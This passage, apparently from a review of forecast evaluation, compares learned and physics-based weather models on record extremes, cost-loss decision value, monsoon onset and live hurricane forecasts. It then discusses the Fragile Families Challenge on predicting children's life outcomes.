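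On the 2020 WeatherBench data, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested, when both started from the same conditions and were scored against the same reference data. Blurring alone therefore doesn't explain the lead of the best learned models on average weather. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. When the learned models started from ERA5 instead, the temperature ranking depended on whether forecasts were scored against ERA5 or ECMWF's real-time estimate.

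Fitting the probabilities to the test data makes the potential CRPS somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to make the same corrections without knowing the outcomes. For HRES, however, the potential CRPS was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. More fundamentally, the method treats each place and variable separately, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts together form a plausible weather map.

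### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether learned models keep their lead in weather beyond anything in their training data. The study covers land outside Antarctica, divided into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value at midnight or noon UTC in the test year counted as a record, so a mild day in February could be a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up about one case in 1,100, too few to have much effect on an average over all weather. They were also not independent, since one heatwave can set records in many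 neighbouring cells.

The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a learned model from Fudan University. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models did better than HRES on wind. For record heat, cold and wind alone, HRES beat all three learned models at almost all lead times, and its lead was largest at short ones.

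Learned models also underestimated how many records would be broken and by what margin. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin, as if each model had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in its training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, which physics-based models avoid because their equations still hold in unprecedented weather. The pattern was the same in 2018, the only other year they tested, and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's real-time estimates.

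### Why scoring only the extremes misleads

A test that includes only the days when an extreme occurred makes a forecaster who always predicts extremes look excellent, because it leaves out the days when those predictions were false alarms. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this problem the "forecaster's dilemma" in 2017.

In a hypothetical set of 100 summer days that no forecaster can tell apart in advance, the temperature reaches 36 °C on 90 days and a record-breaking 42 °C on the other ten.

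| Forecast | RMSE over all 100 days | RMSE over the 10 record days |
|---|---|---|
| The average, 36.6 °C, every day | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 42 °C on a random tenth of days, otherwise 36 °C | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 42 °C every day | 5.7 | 0 |

The first forecaster has the lowest possible squared error, yet it underpredicts every record temperature by more than five degrees. The last forecaster scores best on the record days even though it is useless.

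Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, both raise this problem with the April study. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that even an ideal forecast of the average would fall further short on more extreme records. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve around a normal value $\mu$, and the forecast explains a share $\rho$ of their variance. On days when the temperature turns out to be $y$, the forecast is too low by an average of

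$$(1-\rho)(y-\mu)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the shortfall is 1 degree on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees on days 15 degrees above. The steady growth in error that Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not prove a failure to extrapolate.

But blurring doesn't explain why HRES came first. The second forecaster in the table behaves like a perfect simulation and predicts records as often as they occur, but it still does slightly worse than the average on the record days. To come first on those days, a model must predict records too often, have more information about when they will occur, or be compared with models that have faults besides blurring. HRES also had its largest advantage at short lead times, where blurring should matter least because forecasts explain nearly all of the variance.

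The choice of reference data may partly explain why the rankings differ. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the main learned models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's real-time estimates. The two references differ most noticeably at short lead times. When they counted records in the real-time estimates instead of ERA5, the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of single-value models for 2020 can reverse when only the reference changes.

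Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the forecaster's dilemma. The first counted false alarms as well as misses, and HRES still identified records better than the learned models. This is the stronger evidence for their conclusion, though each model was again compared with its own reference. The second selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where HRES and GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES again performed better, but this selection leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone.

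### The same forecasts under five measures

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, examined the disagreement directly in October 2026. They used forecasts for 2022 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model. They kept the grid, the reference and the 1979–2017 record thresholds the same for all four models and changed only the measure.

Across all weather, Aurora generally predicted temperature best after the first day, by both squared error and potential CRPS. When squared error was calculated only over observed records, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, as it had in the April study.

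The next measure, a threshold-weighted squared error, includes every case but counts only the part of each error that lies beyond the record. By this measure, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first. On a potential CRPS restricted to values beyond the record, HRES did not consistently lead. Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium and long lead times, and the models' wind scores were closer together.

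The next table shows why the order changes. For every 100 records that occurred, it gives each model's number of correct predictions and false alarms over all lead times from one to ten days. The counts are calculated from the miss rates and false alarm ratios that Biegert and colleagues report.

| Model | Heat: correct | Heat: false | Cold: correct | Cold: false | Wind: correct | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
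| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES correctly predicted about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. It predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, which improves its score when the measure includes only observed records. It did not predict too many cold or wind records, so its lead on those needs another explanation. One possibility is that the forecasts were compared with the same estimates that HRES starts from. Biegert and colleagues concede that this choice arguably favours HRES slightly.

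The threshold-weighted squared error also builds in a preference, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. Suppose the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C gets a penalty of 12. This difference arises because the measure still rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. False alarms accounted for 86% of HRES's penalty on heat records. Someone who would rather have three needless warnings than miss one heatwave would want a different measure.

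Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into two parts. The first measures how well a model's output distinguishes record-breaking cases from others, and the second measures how far the output is from the average outcome it should predict. The models scored similarly on the first part, except Pangu-Weather, which was consistently worst. Most of the differences between models came from the second part, which statistical correction can reduce. This weakens the claim that learned models' forecasts contain less information about unprecedented weather, at least for the three learned models tested.

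### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Zhang and colleagues expected learned models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because they train on the same past weather. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by comparing learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested Google's WeatherNext 2 and a second learned ensemble, WeatherGen. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't, so the score penalizes both misses and false alarms. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records was 24% better than that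 of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble. The figure for WeatherNext 2 was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, so its raw ensemble was mostly too cool and too narrow. The learned models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble, which then predicted records too often. Observations from weather stations gave the same overall result.

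Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They extended the record period to 2021, the last year of WeatherNext 2's training data, so that every record was also new to that model. To focus on extremes without selecting cases by their outcomes, they computed the CRPS only over values beyond the old record $u$:

$$\int_{u}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

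The measure scores every day, including days without a record temperature. If $u$ is 40 °C and the temperature reaches only 38 °C, it still penalizes a forecast that gave a high probability of more than 40 °C.

With ERA5 as the reference, the learned ensembles predicted heat and cold records better than ECMWF's ensemble at almost every lead time from two to ten days, including records broken by a wide margin. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted extreme heat too often. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, but they used ECMWF's real-time estimates as the reference. The studies also differ in grid and record period, so the reference may not be the only reason for the opposite findings. For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

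Newer models therefore change the April result for heat and cold, but the evidence that they change it for wind is weaker. Neither study directly repeats the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which used single forecasts for 2018 and 2020, because both compare ensembles with ensembles over one year.

### Testing against particular disasters

All these studies score one variable at a time, mostly against reconstructions of the weather. McGovern and colleagues instead built Extreme Weather Bench around actual events from 2020 to 2024. It covers heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods). Where possible, they compare forecasts with station readings, storm reports and recorded cyclone tracks.

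Each hazard has its own measures. For a heatwave, they include the error in the warmest overnight low, because hot nights stop people from cooling down and increase deaths. For a cyclone, they include the errors in the forecast place and time of landfall, which avoid the double penalty by measuring the displacement directly.

Choosing events because they were disastrous brings back the forecaster's dilemma, since it can hide a model's tendency to predict disasters too readily. McGovern and colleagues therefore added less extreme events for heat, freezes and thunderstorms, but not yet for cyclones and atmospheric rivers. The list of disasters is also uneven, because outside the United States the team had to rely partly on news reports and suggestions from colleagues.

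One study compared ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, with its learned model, AIFS, and two other learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, and no learned model did better on the overnight low. All three beat HRES on the less extreme temperature events. For severe thunderstorms, the learned models predicted the affected area better during major outbreaks but tended to overestimate the danger on marginal days, whereas they tended to underestimate how extreme record temperatures would be.

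## From forecast accuracy to the choice of a weather model for use

People choose a weather model to help them make decisions, and the most accurate model does not always lead to the best decisions. McGovern and colleagues use the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 distinction between a forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches the weather, and its value to the people who use it. More accurate forecasts are usually more valuable, but a model can be very accurate about weather that affects nobody's plans.

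### When to act on a forecast

The simplest way to calculate value is the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event, such as a frost. Without protection, the user loses $L$ if the event happens. Suppose that protection always works and that the event has probability $p$. Protecting costs $C$ whatever happens, and not protecting costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect when

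$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A grower who can save a \$10,000 crop by spending \$1,000 on heating should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. A second grower, with the same crop but heating costs of \$6,000, should heat only when the chance is above 60%. A forecast that gives probabilities can serve both growers, while one that gives only "frost" or "no frost" has a built-in threshold that may suit neither.

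Suppose two forecasting systems of this yes-or-no kind cover the same 1,000 days, on 100 of which the event happens.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70 | 90 |
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 30 | 110 |
| Total errors | 60 | 120 |
| Total cost to a user | $100C+30L$ | $200C+10L$ |

System A makes half as many errors as B, but B is cheaper for any user whose cost of protecting is below a fifth of the loss, because $200C+10L$ is then less than $100C+30L$. The first grower would pay \$400,000 in total with A and \$300,000 with B. The second would pay \$900,000 with A and \$1,300,000 with B. Neither system is useful if the cost is below 1.25% of the loss, when protecting every day is cheapest, or above 70%, when never protecting is cheapest.

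The same calculation applies to the forecasts of record-breaking heat in the previous section. HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, correctly predicted far more heat records than the learned model Aurora but also raised far more false alarms. Given those counts, HRES is cheaper for users whose cost of acting is below about 23% of the loss, and Aurora is cheaper for everyone else who acts on these forecasts.

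Even standard accuracy scores contain an assumption about users. Let $c$ be a user's ratio of cost to loss, and measure all costs in units of the loss. A false alarm wastes $c$, and a miss wastes $1-c$, because protection would have cost $c$ anyway. When the forecast probability is $p$, the users with $c$ below $p$ protect and the others don't. If users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average waste is

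$$\int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2}\quad\text{without the event,}\qquad \int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\quad\text{with it}$$

Both are exactly half the forecast's Brier score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold of temperature or wind. A ranking by CRPS therefore gives equal weight to every threshold and cost ratio a user might have. A particular grower has only one of each, so the best model for that grower may not be the one ranked first.

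### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether this happens with real forecasts. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a learned model that also produces a range of possible outcomes. For each starting time in 2021, both models made 50 forecasts of up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig simulated European users who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast.

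In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop. The crop dies at or below a threshold between −4 °C and 4 °C, is safe at three degrees or more above it, and suffers partial damage in between. A missed frost costs $10r$ and needless protection costs $10(1-r)$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. Outside the zone of partial damage, it is best to protect when the chance of frost is above $1-r$, so $1-r$ corresponds to $C/L$. The heat task has the same design, with thresholds from 30 °C to 38 °C. In the wind task, an offshore wind farm promises one of ten levels of output or switches off its turbines. It earns more for a higher promise but pays a penalty if it falls short.

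Besides the costs that users paid, Raeth and Ludwig measured decision calibration, which means that a forecast leads users to expect the costs they then incur. The cost gap measures departures from it:

$$C_{\text{gap}}=\big|C_{\text{expected}}-C_{\text{observed}}\big|$$

If a forecast implies that frost will cost a grower \$200 and the frost actually costs \$300, the gap is \$100. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel. But this also penalizes justified uncertainty. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the user accepts the risk of losing \$10 if it does. The expected cost is \$3, but the actual cost is always \$0 or \$10, so the average gap is \$4.20 even if the forecast probability is exactly right. The observed cost is therefore a better guide than the average gap for choosing a model.

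The two models had similar CRPS for night temperatures, with ArchesWeatherGen slightly worse 7 and 10 days ahead. But in the frost task, which model led to lower costs depended on the crop. At 15 days, ArchesWeatherGen led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for delicate ones. In the heat task, it led to costs up to 9% lower at high thresholds 10 days ahead. Its cost gaps also compared better with ECMWF's around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

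The wind task showed only small differences. Most wind power trading takes place one day ahead. At that lead time, ArchesWeatherGen had a slightly worse CRPS but a smaller cost gap when the penalty was highest. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the rankings changed less here because the wind farm's decision, like the CRPS, depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

These results show that the order of two models can change between similar decisions, but not which model a grower should use. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any published cost functions, perhaps because real ones are commercially sensitive, so they had to invent their own. They also scored each model against a different estimate of the weather, which can affect a close ranking. The clearest differences in the frost task appeared 15 days ahead, but a grower can usually wait until much closer to the night to decide whether to heat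 an orchard.

### A benchmark for planting dates

Some researchers have built benchmarks around a real decision. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) does this for farmers in India who rely on the summer monsoon and must decide when to plant. A farmer who plants after an early burst of rain may lose the whole crop if a dry spell follows, so the most useful forecast is the date when continuous rain will begin locally. Most public forecasts had covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip.

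The team defined local onset as the start of the first five-day rainy period with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place. They based this definition on an older farming index, which also requires that no ten-day dry spell follow within 30 days. Applying that rule to an onset five days away would require predicting about 35 days of rain, so the team replaced it with a condition based on the usual date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. This made the index practical but less strict about false starts, and the organizers later avoided sending forecasts to areas where dry spells often follow the onset.

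The baseline was the average onset date in past years, which many farmers already know. The team took the true onset dates from India's rain gauge network instead of ERA5, which is too dry in northwestern India and too wet in the southeast. They started forecasts twice a week from the beginning of May, regardless of the actual onset date, so that models could produce false alarms as they would in practice.

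The comparison covered ECMWF's physics-based model and six AI models: ECMWF's AIFS, Google's GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, and the Chinese models FuXi and FuXi-S2S. NeuralGCM combines learned parts with physical equations. In central India, most models predicted the onset date about two days more accurately than the baseline when onset was up to 15 days away. Beyond that, most were no better than the baseline, although a few retained some skill for about three weeks. No model was best on every measure and in every region.

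The monsoon arrives once a year, so the test period from 2019 to 2024 contained just six onsets for each place. The team therefore also tested the publicly available models on the years 1965 to 1978, before most of their training data begin. The models' advantage over the baseline grew when these years were included, but mainly because the baseline did worse. Estimates of the starting conditions are also less reliable for the years before weather satellites.

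The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM for reasons that a ranking by average error would not have shown. They excluded FuXi-S2S because they could not run it on live data, GraphCast because it lacked skill several weeks ahead, and FuXi because in some summers it predicted no onset at all. GenCast did as well as or better than the others over the combined 20 years, but it needed about 100 times as much computing, so the team could not test it quickly on further periods.

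India's agriculture ministry led the project that used the forecasts. It combined the two models with historical rainfall statistics, partly because the models' own probabilities were overconfident, and texted the resulting probabilities to about 38 million farmers in 2025. That year the monsoon reached Kerala very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. In forecasts from 20 May, both models had predicted heavy rain in the south, followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. This was a difficult test because the pause could not be predicted from the average dates of past years. But it was only one season, and the accuracy of onset dates doesn't measure how much farmers gained from the forecasts.

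### Hurricane forecasts in real time

The US National Hurricane Center tests models under working conditions every year. Every six hours, it issues an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind speed. After the season, it compares these forecasts and the models' forecasts with its final reconstruction of each storm. The center first used AI weather models in live forecasting in 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. The table shows that season's average errors, converted to metric units, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Both errors in each row are based on the same set of forecasts.

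| Region and lead time | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Wind speed: official | Wind speed: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 17 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 27 km/h | 27 km/h |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 38 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 15 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 19 km/h | 24 km/h |
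| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 26 km/h | 31 km/h |

DeepMind's model predicted tracks better than the official forecast up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. For wind speed, the two were about equal in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was better in the eastern Pacific at every lead time. The track results for 2025 contradict Wallace Hogsett's statement in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skillful than any individual model.

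The gap in track errors continued in 2026. According to Lowry, DeepMind's track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its errors in storm strength were about the same as the official forecast's. The best strength forecasts came from the center's HCCA method, which combines several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting their biases. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center has also added DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts.

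NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic that year, of which only one, Isaias, became a hurricane. Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in October. This was an impressive forecast, but one hurricane is little evidence of a model's average accuracy. The Pacific had a record number of storms, so most of the evidence for 2026 probably comes from there.

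ECMWF's results are another reason to judge track and strength separately. Its learned model AIFS is in regular use, and the hurricane center consults ECMWF's AI forecasts along with DeepMind's. Lowry reports that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's and better than ECMWF's physics-based model. But its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut these errors to about a third of their previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. The correction so far covers only the single forecast, not the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer, and its accuracy on new storms has not yet been established.

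### What live tests add and what they miss

Live tests rule out adaptive reuse, because nobody can tune a model on storms that have not formed. They also show whether a model works with the data available at the time and delivers its forecasts on time. The hurricane center publishes each forecast three hours after its nominal starting time, but the main US physics-based model takes about an hour longer. Forecasters therefore take that model's previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position, and the center's comparison scores this adjusted version. A benchmark that starts every model from the same finished reconstruction of the weather would not measure the effect of this delay or of gaps in service. In 2025, DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison leaves those storms out.

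Live evidence accumulates slowly, however. The five-day track errors for the Atlantic in 2025 come from 59 forecasts of at most 11 named storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The official forecast's 9 km advantage could easily be due to chance. Models also change quickly. DeepMind and the center are already working on a successor to the current model, which may no longer be in use by the time several seasons of results are available.

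Forecasters at the center could see the DeepMind model's output before they issued their own forecasts, so comparing the two doesn't show how well the forecasters would have done without the model. It does show that they would have had lower average track errors at many lead times if they had copied the model's forecasts.

Copying the model could have made the forecasts harder to use, though. Models can shift a storm's predicted path sharply from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer gradual changes, even at some loss of accuracy. An official who has ordered an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its predicted track at first shifted far more between runs. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official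 forecasts were steadier than several leading models from 2023 to 2025, but their comparison does not include DeepMind's model.

Average track error also does not measure the harm a bad forecast can do. An error of 100 km counts the same over open ocean as near a city. The center scores a track forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. A model that predicts a storm will last days longer than it does therefore gets no penalty in these averages, although people may have prepared for the storm. The center separately checks its own forecasts of whether storms will form.

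### Planning an electricity supply

Freiesleben and Zezulka use energy planning to show what else a WeatherBench ranking leaves out. An energy company needs forecasts of sunshine and wind to decide how much backup power to prepare from fossil fuels. If it expects too much sunshine, it may have too little backup and risk a blackout. If it expects too little, it pays for power it doesn't need. (Their preprint links blackouts to underestimating sunshine, but their proposed measure makes sense only the other way round.)

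Suppose each missing megawatt costs the company four times as much as each surplus one, and solar output is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 megawatts. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 75 megawatts. If the company plans for $x$ megawatts, raising the plan slightly saves 1 unit per megawatt when output turns out higher and costs 4 when it turns out lower. The best plan balances the two:

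$$4\,P(Y<x)=P(Y>x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(Y<x)=\tfrac{1}{5}$$

Here $Y$ is the actual output, so the company should plan for 60 megawatts. Its average cost would be 20 units, compared with about 31 if it planned for 75. To find this plan, it needs to know how uncertain the forecast is. GraphCast gives only a single value, so the company would have to estimate the uncertainty from the model's past errors or use an ensemble. DeepMind's cyclone forecasts, by contrast, can include 1,000 scenarios for one storm.

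A model in daily use also needs live inputs, because ERA5 becomes available only after several days. The model has to start from a faster, less complete estimate of the atmosphere. For the Indian forecasts, the American data supplied to NeuralGCM lacked two cloud variables and covered only 33 of the 37 atmospheric levels the model needed, so Masiwal and colleagues had to calculate the missing values. For the forecast of 20 May 2025, they found little overall difference between starting from live data and starting from ERA5, but this may not hold for other dates.

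Resolution matters because an energy company needs forecasts for particular wind farms. WeatherBench tests models at ERA5's resolution, about 28 km at the equator, or on coarser grids. Freiesleben and Zezulka noted in 2025 that users who needed finer detail still depended on physics-based models. A model that ranks first on these grids may miss the effect of a ridge or a coastline on the wind at a single site.

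Learned models have an advantage in speed, which the ranking doesn't measure. A model that finishes in minutes can use newer observations or run many more scenarios before a deadline. But learned models differ greatly in how much computing they need, as GenCast's exclusion from the monsoon project showed.

Finally, someone must be accountable for the forecast. Laws or internal rules may require a company to explain how it reached a decision, but GraphCast's internal workings are hard to interpret. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the same is true of established statistical forecasting and climate models, so this is not a reason to reject only learned models. The hurricane center leaves responsibility with its forecasters, who compare the models with live aircraft and satellite observations. Public code makes outside checks easier, and Google DeepMind released its cyclone model as open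 source in August 2026.

Freiesleben and Zezulka regard most of these gaps as limits of current practice rather than of benchmarks in general. WeatherBench lets users define their own measures and request additions, so the energy company could penalize overestimates of sunshine four times as heavily and rank the models again. This would narrow the gap considerably, provided the company knows its costs and they stay stable. If the price of backup power doubles, a different model may become the best choice even if the forecasts stay the same.

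A custom measure still can't be used to test a live data feed or determine who is responsible for a bad forecast. The company could use its measure to select two or three candidates, then run them for a season alongside its existing system, recording what decisions it would have made with each and what those decisions would have cost.

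## The Fragile Families Challenge and the limits of predicting life outcomes

People mostly use WeatherBench to choose a model, but the organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge wanted to know how well anyone could predict what would happen to a child or a family. If hundreds of researchers all predicted badly, one team's lack of skill couldn't explain the result. But as in the hospital example, the cause could still be missing information or too little data rather than chance.

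### The survey and the contest

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study began with thousands of births in 20 large US cities around 2000. Its designers wanted to understand families formed by unmarried parents, so they included a large share of such families. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the birth and returned when the child was about 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They later added interviews with teachers and the children, and visited homes to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and observe the neighborhood.

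By 2017, the interviews at age 15 were complete, but only the study's own team had access to the results. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used this opportunity to hold a contest, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave participants 12,942 features (recorded pieces of information) about each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. They left out genetic and geographic data to protect privacy. About 73% of the entries in the table were blank, often because a question did not apply to a family or someone had missed an interview.

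Participants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the others. The organizers used an eighth of the families to score a public leaderboard during the contest and the remaining three-eighths, the holdout set, for the final scores. Of the 457 researchers who applied, many worked in teams, and 160 teams made valid submissions. Their methods ranged from simple regressions to neural networks and combinations of many models.

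The task was easier than a real forecast because participants already knew the age-15 outcomes of some families and could learn from them. Someone making a real forecast for nine-year-olds would have to learn from children born earlier.

### The scores

The organizers measured mean squared error and converted it to an out-of-sample $R^2$. If $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ the average outcome in the training data, then

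$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{holdout}}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i\in\text{holdout}}(y_i-\bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that predicts the training average for every family scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best score for each outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | How the survey measured it | Best $R^2$ |
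|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 11 questions, for example on hunger and unpaid bills | 0.23 |
| Grade point average (GPA) | The child's own report of grades in four subjects | 0.19 |
| Grit | Four questions about perseverance | 0.06 |
| Eviction | Whether the family lost its home over missed rent or mortgage payments | 0.05 |
| Job training | Whether the main caregiver took part in any | 0.05 |
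| Lay-off | Whether the main caregiver's employer had laid them off since the child was nine | 0.03 |

Grades could range from 1 to 4. Predicting that every child would get the average grade gave a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.65 grade points. The best model reduced it to about 0.59.

Salganik and colleagues compared the submissions with a baseline that used only four features. Three described the mother at the child's birth: race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many were worse. Some models had an $R^2$ near 1 on their training families, but such models typically scored close to 0 on the holdout set.

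In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Matthew Salganik said the results had greatly surprised him because he had expected machine learning and such a rich dataset to produce more accurate predictions. Data scientists and policymakers often had high expectations too. When Salganik asked audiences to guess the scores before seeing them, social scientists tended to guess lower than data scientists.

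### An uncertain winner and a clear result

The holdout set was too small to identify the best model for some outcomes. The organizers tested how stable the rankings were by drawing random samples of families from the holdout set, with replacement, and ranking the models again on each sample. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a different model came first in more than half of the samples for grades and in nearly a quarter for grit. There is therefore little reason to prefer the winning method for predicting grades to its closest rivals.

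The same uncertainty barely weakens the claim that every team did badly. The holdout set contained 886 children with known grades, so by a rough calculation, chance would typically move an $R^2$ of 0.19 by 0.02 or 0.03. That is enough to reorder models with nearly equal scores but far too little to turn a poor score into a good one. Because of the winner's curse, the best model's true performance is also probably a little worse than its score, the highest of 160, which strengthens the claim.

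### What no model can remove, and what a better one could

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts. They call people "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every recorded feature. Let $m(x)$ be the average outcome among people with features $x$, and let $\hat{f}_S$ be a model trained on the sample $S$. For a new person,

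$$Y-\hat{f}_S(X)=\big[Y-m(X)\big]+\big[m(X)-\hat{f}_S(X)\big]$$

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, but its average is zero. A model must give observationally identical people the same prediction, and their outcomes lie above and below $m(X)$ by amounts that cancel out. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}_S(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{Bayes error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}_S(X)-m(X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

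The Bayes error, which Lundberg and colleagues call "irreducible error", is the lowest expected error any model could reach with these features. Learning error is the part of a model's error that more training data or a better method could remove.

Suppose a survey records only whether a child reads well at age nine, and half of the children do. Good readers are equally likely to have a later GPA of 3.5 or 2.5, and the others 3.0 or 2.0. The best possible predictions are 3.0 for good readers and 2.5 for the rest. These are always off by half a point, so the Bayes error is $0.5^2=0.25$. A model that predicts 3.2 and 2.4 has an additional learning error of $(0.2^2+0.1^2)/2=0.025$. With enough training data, a good learning algorithm could remove the learning error but not the Bayes error.

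Suppose the survey also records whether someone helps the child with homework. Half of the children in each reading group have help, and 80% of them get the higher of the two possible grades, compared with 20% of those without help. A model that uses both features can reach an error of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so the Bayes error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16 although nothing about the children has changed. The Bayes error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of recorded features, and a high Bayes error with one survey doesn't prove that life outcomes are a matter of chance.

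Even this limited kind of unpredictability is hard to establish from the challenge. The best model for grades had an $R^2$ of 0.19, so its squared error was still 81% of the error from predicting the average for every child. If perfect use of the survey would have given an $R^2$ of 0.20, the teams captured nearly all the variation that the survey could predict, but if it would have given 0.60, they missed most of it. The challenge results are compatible with either possibility.

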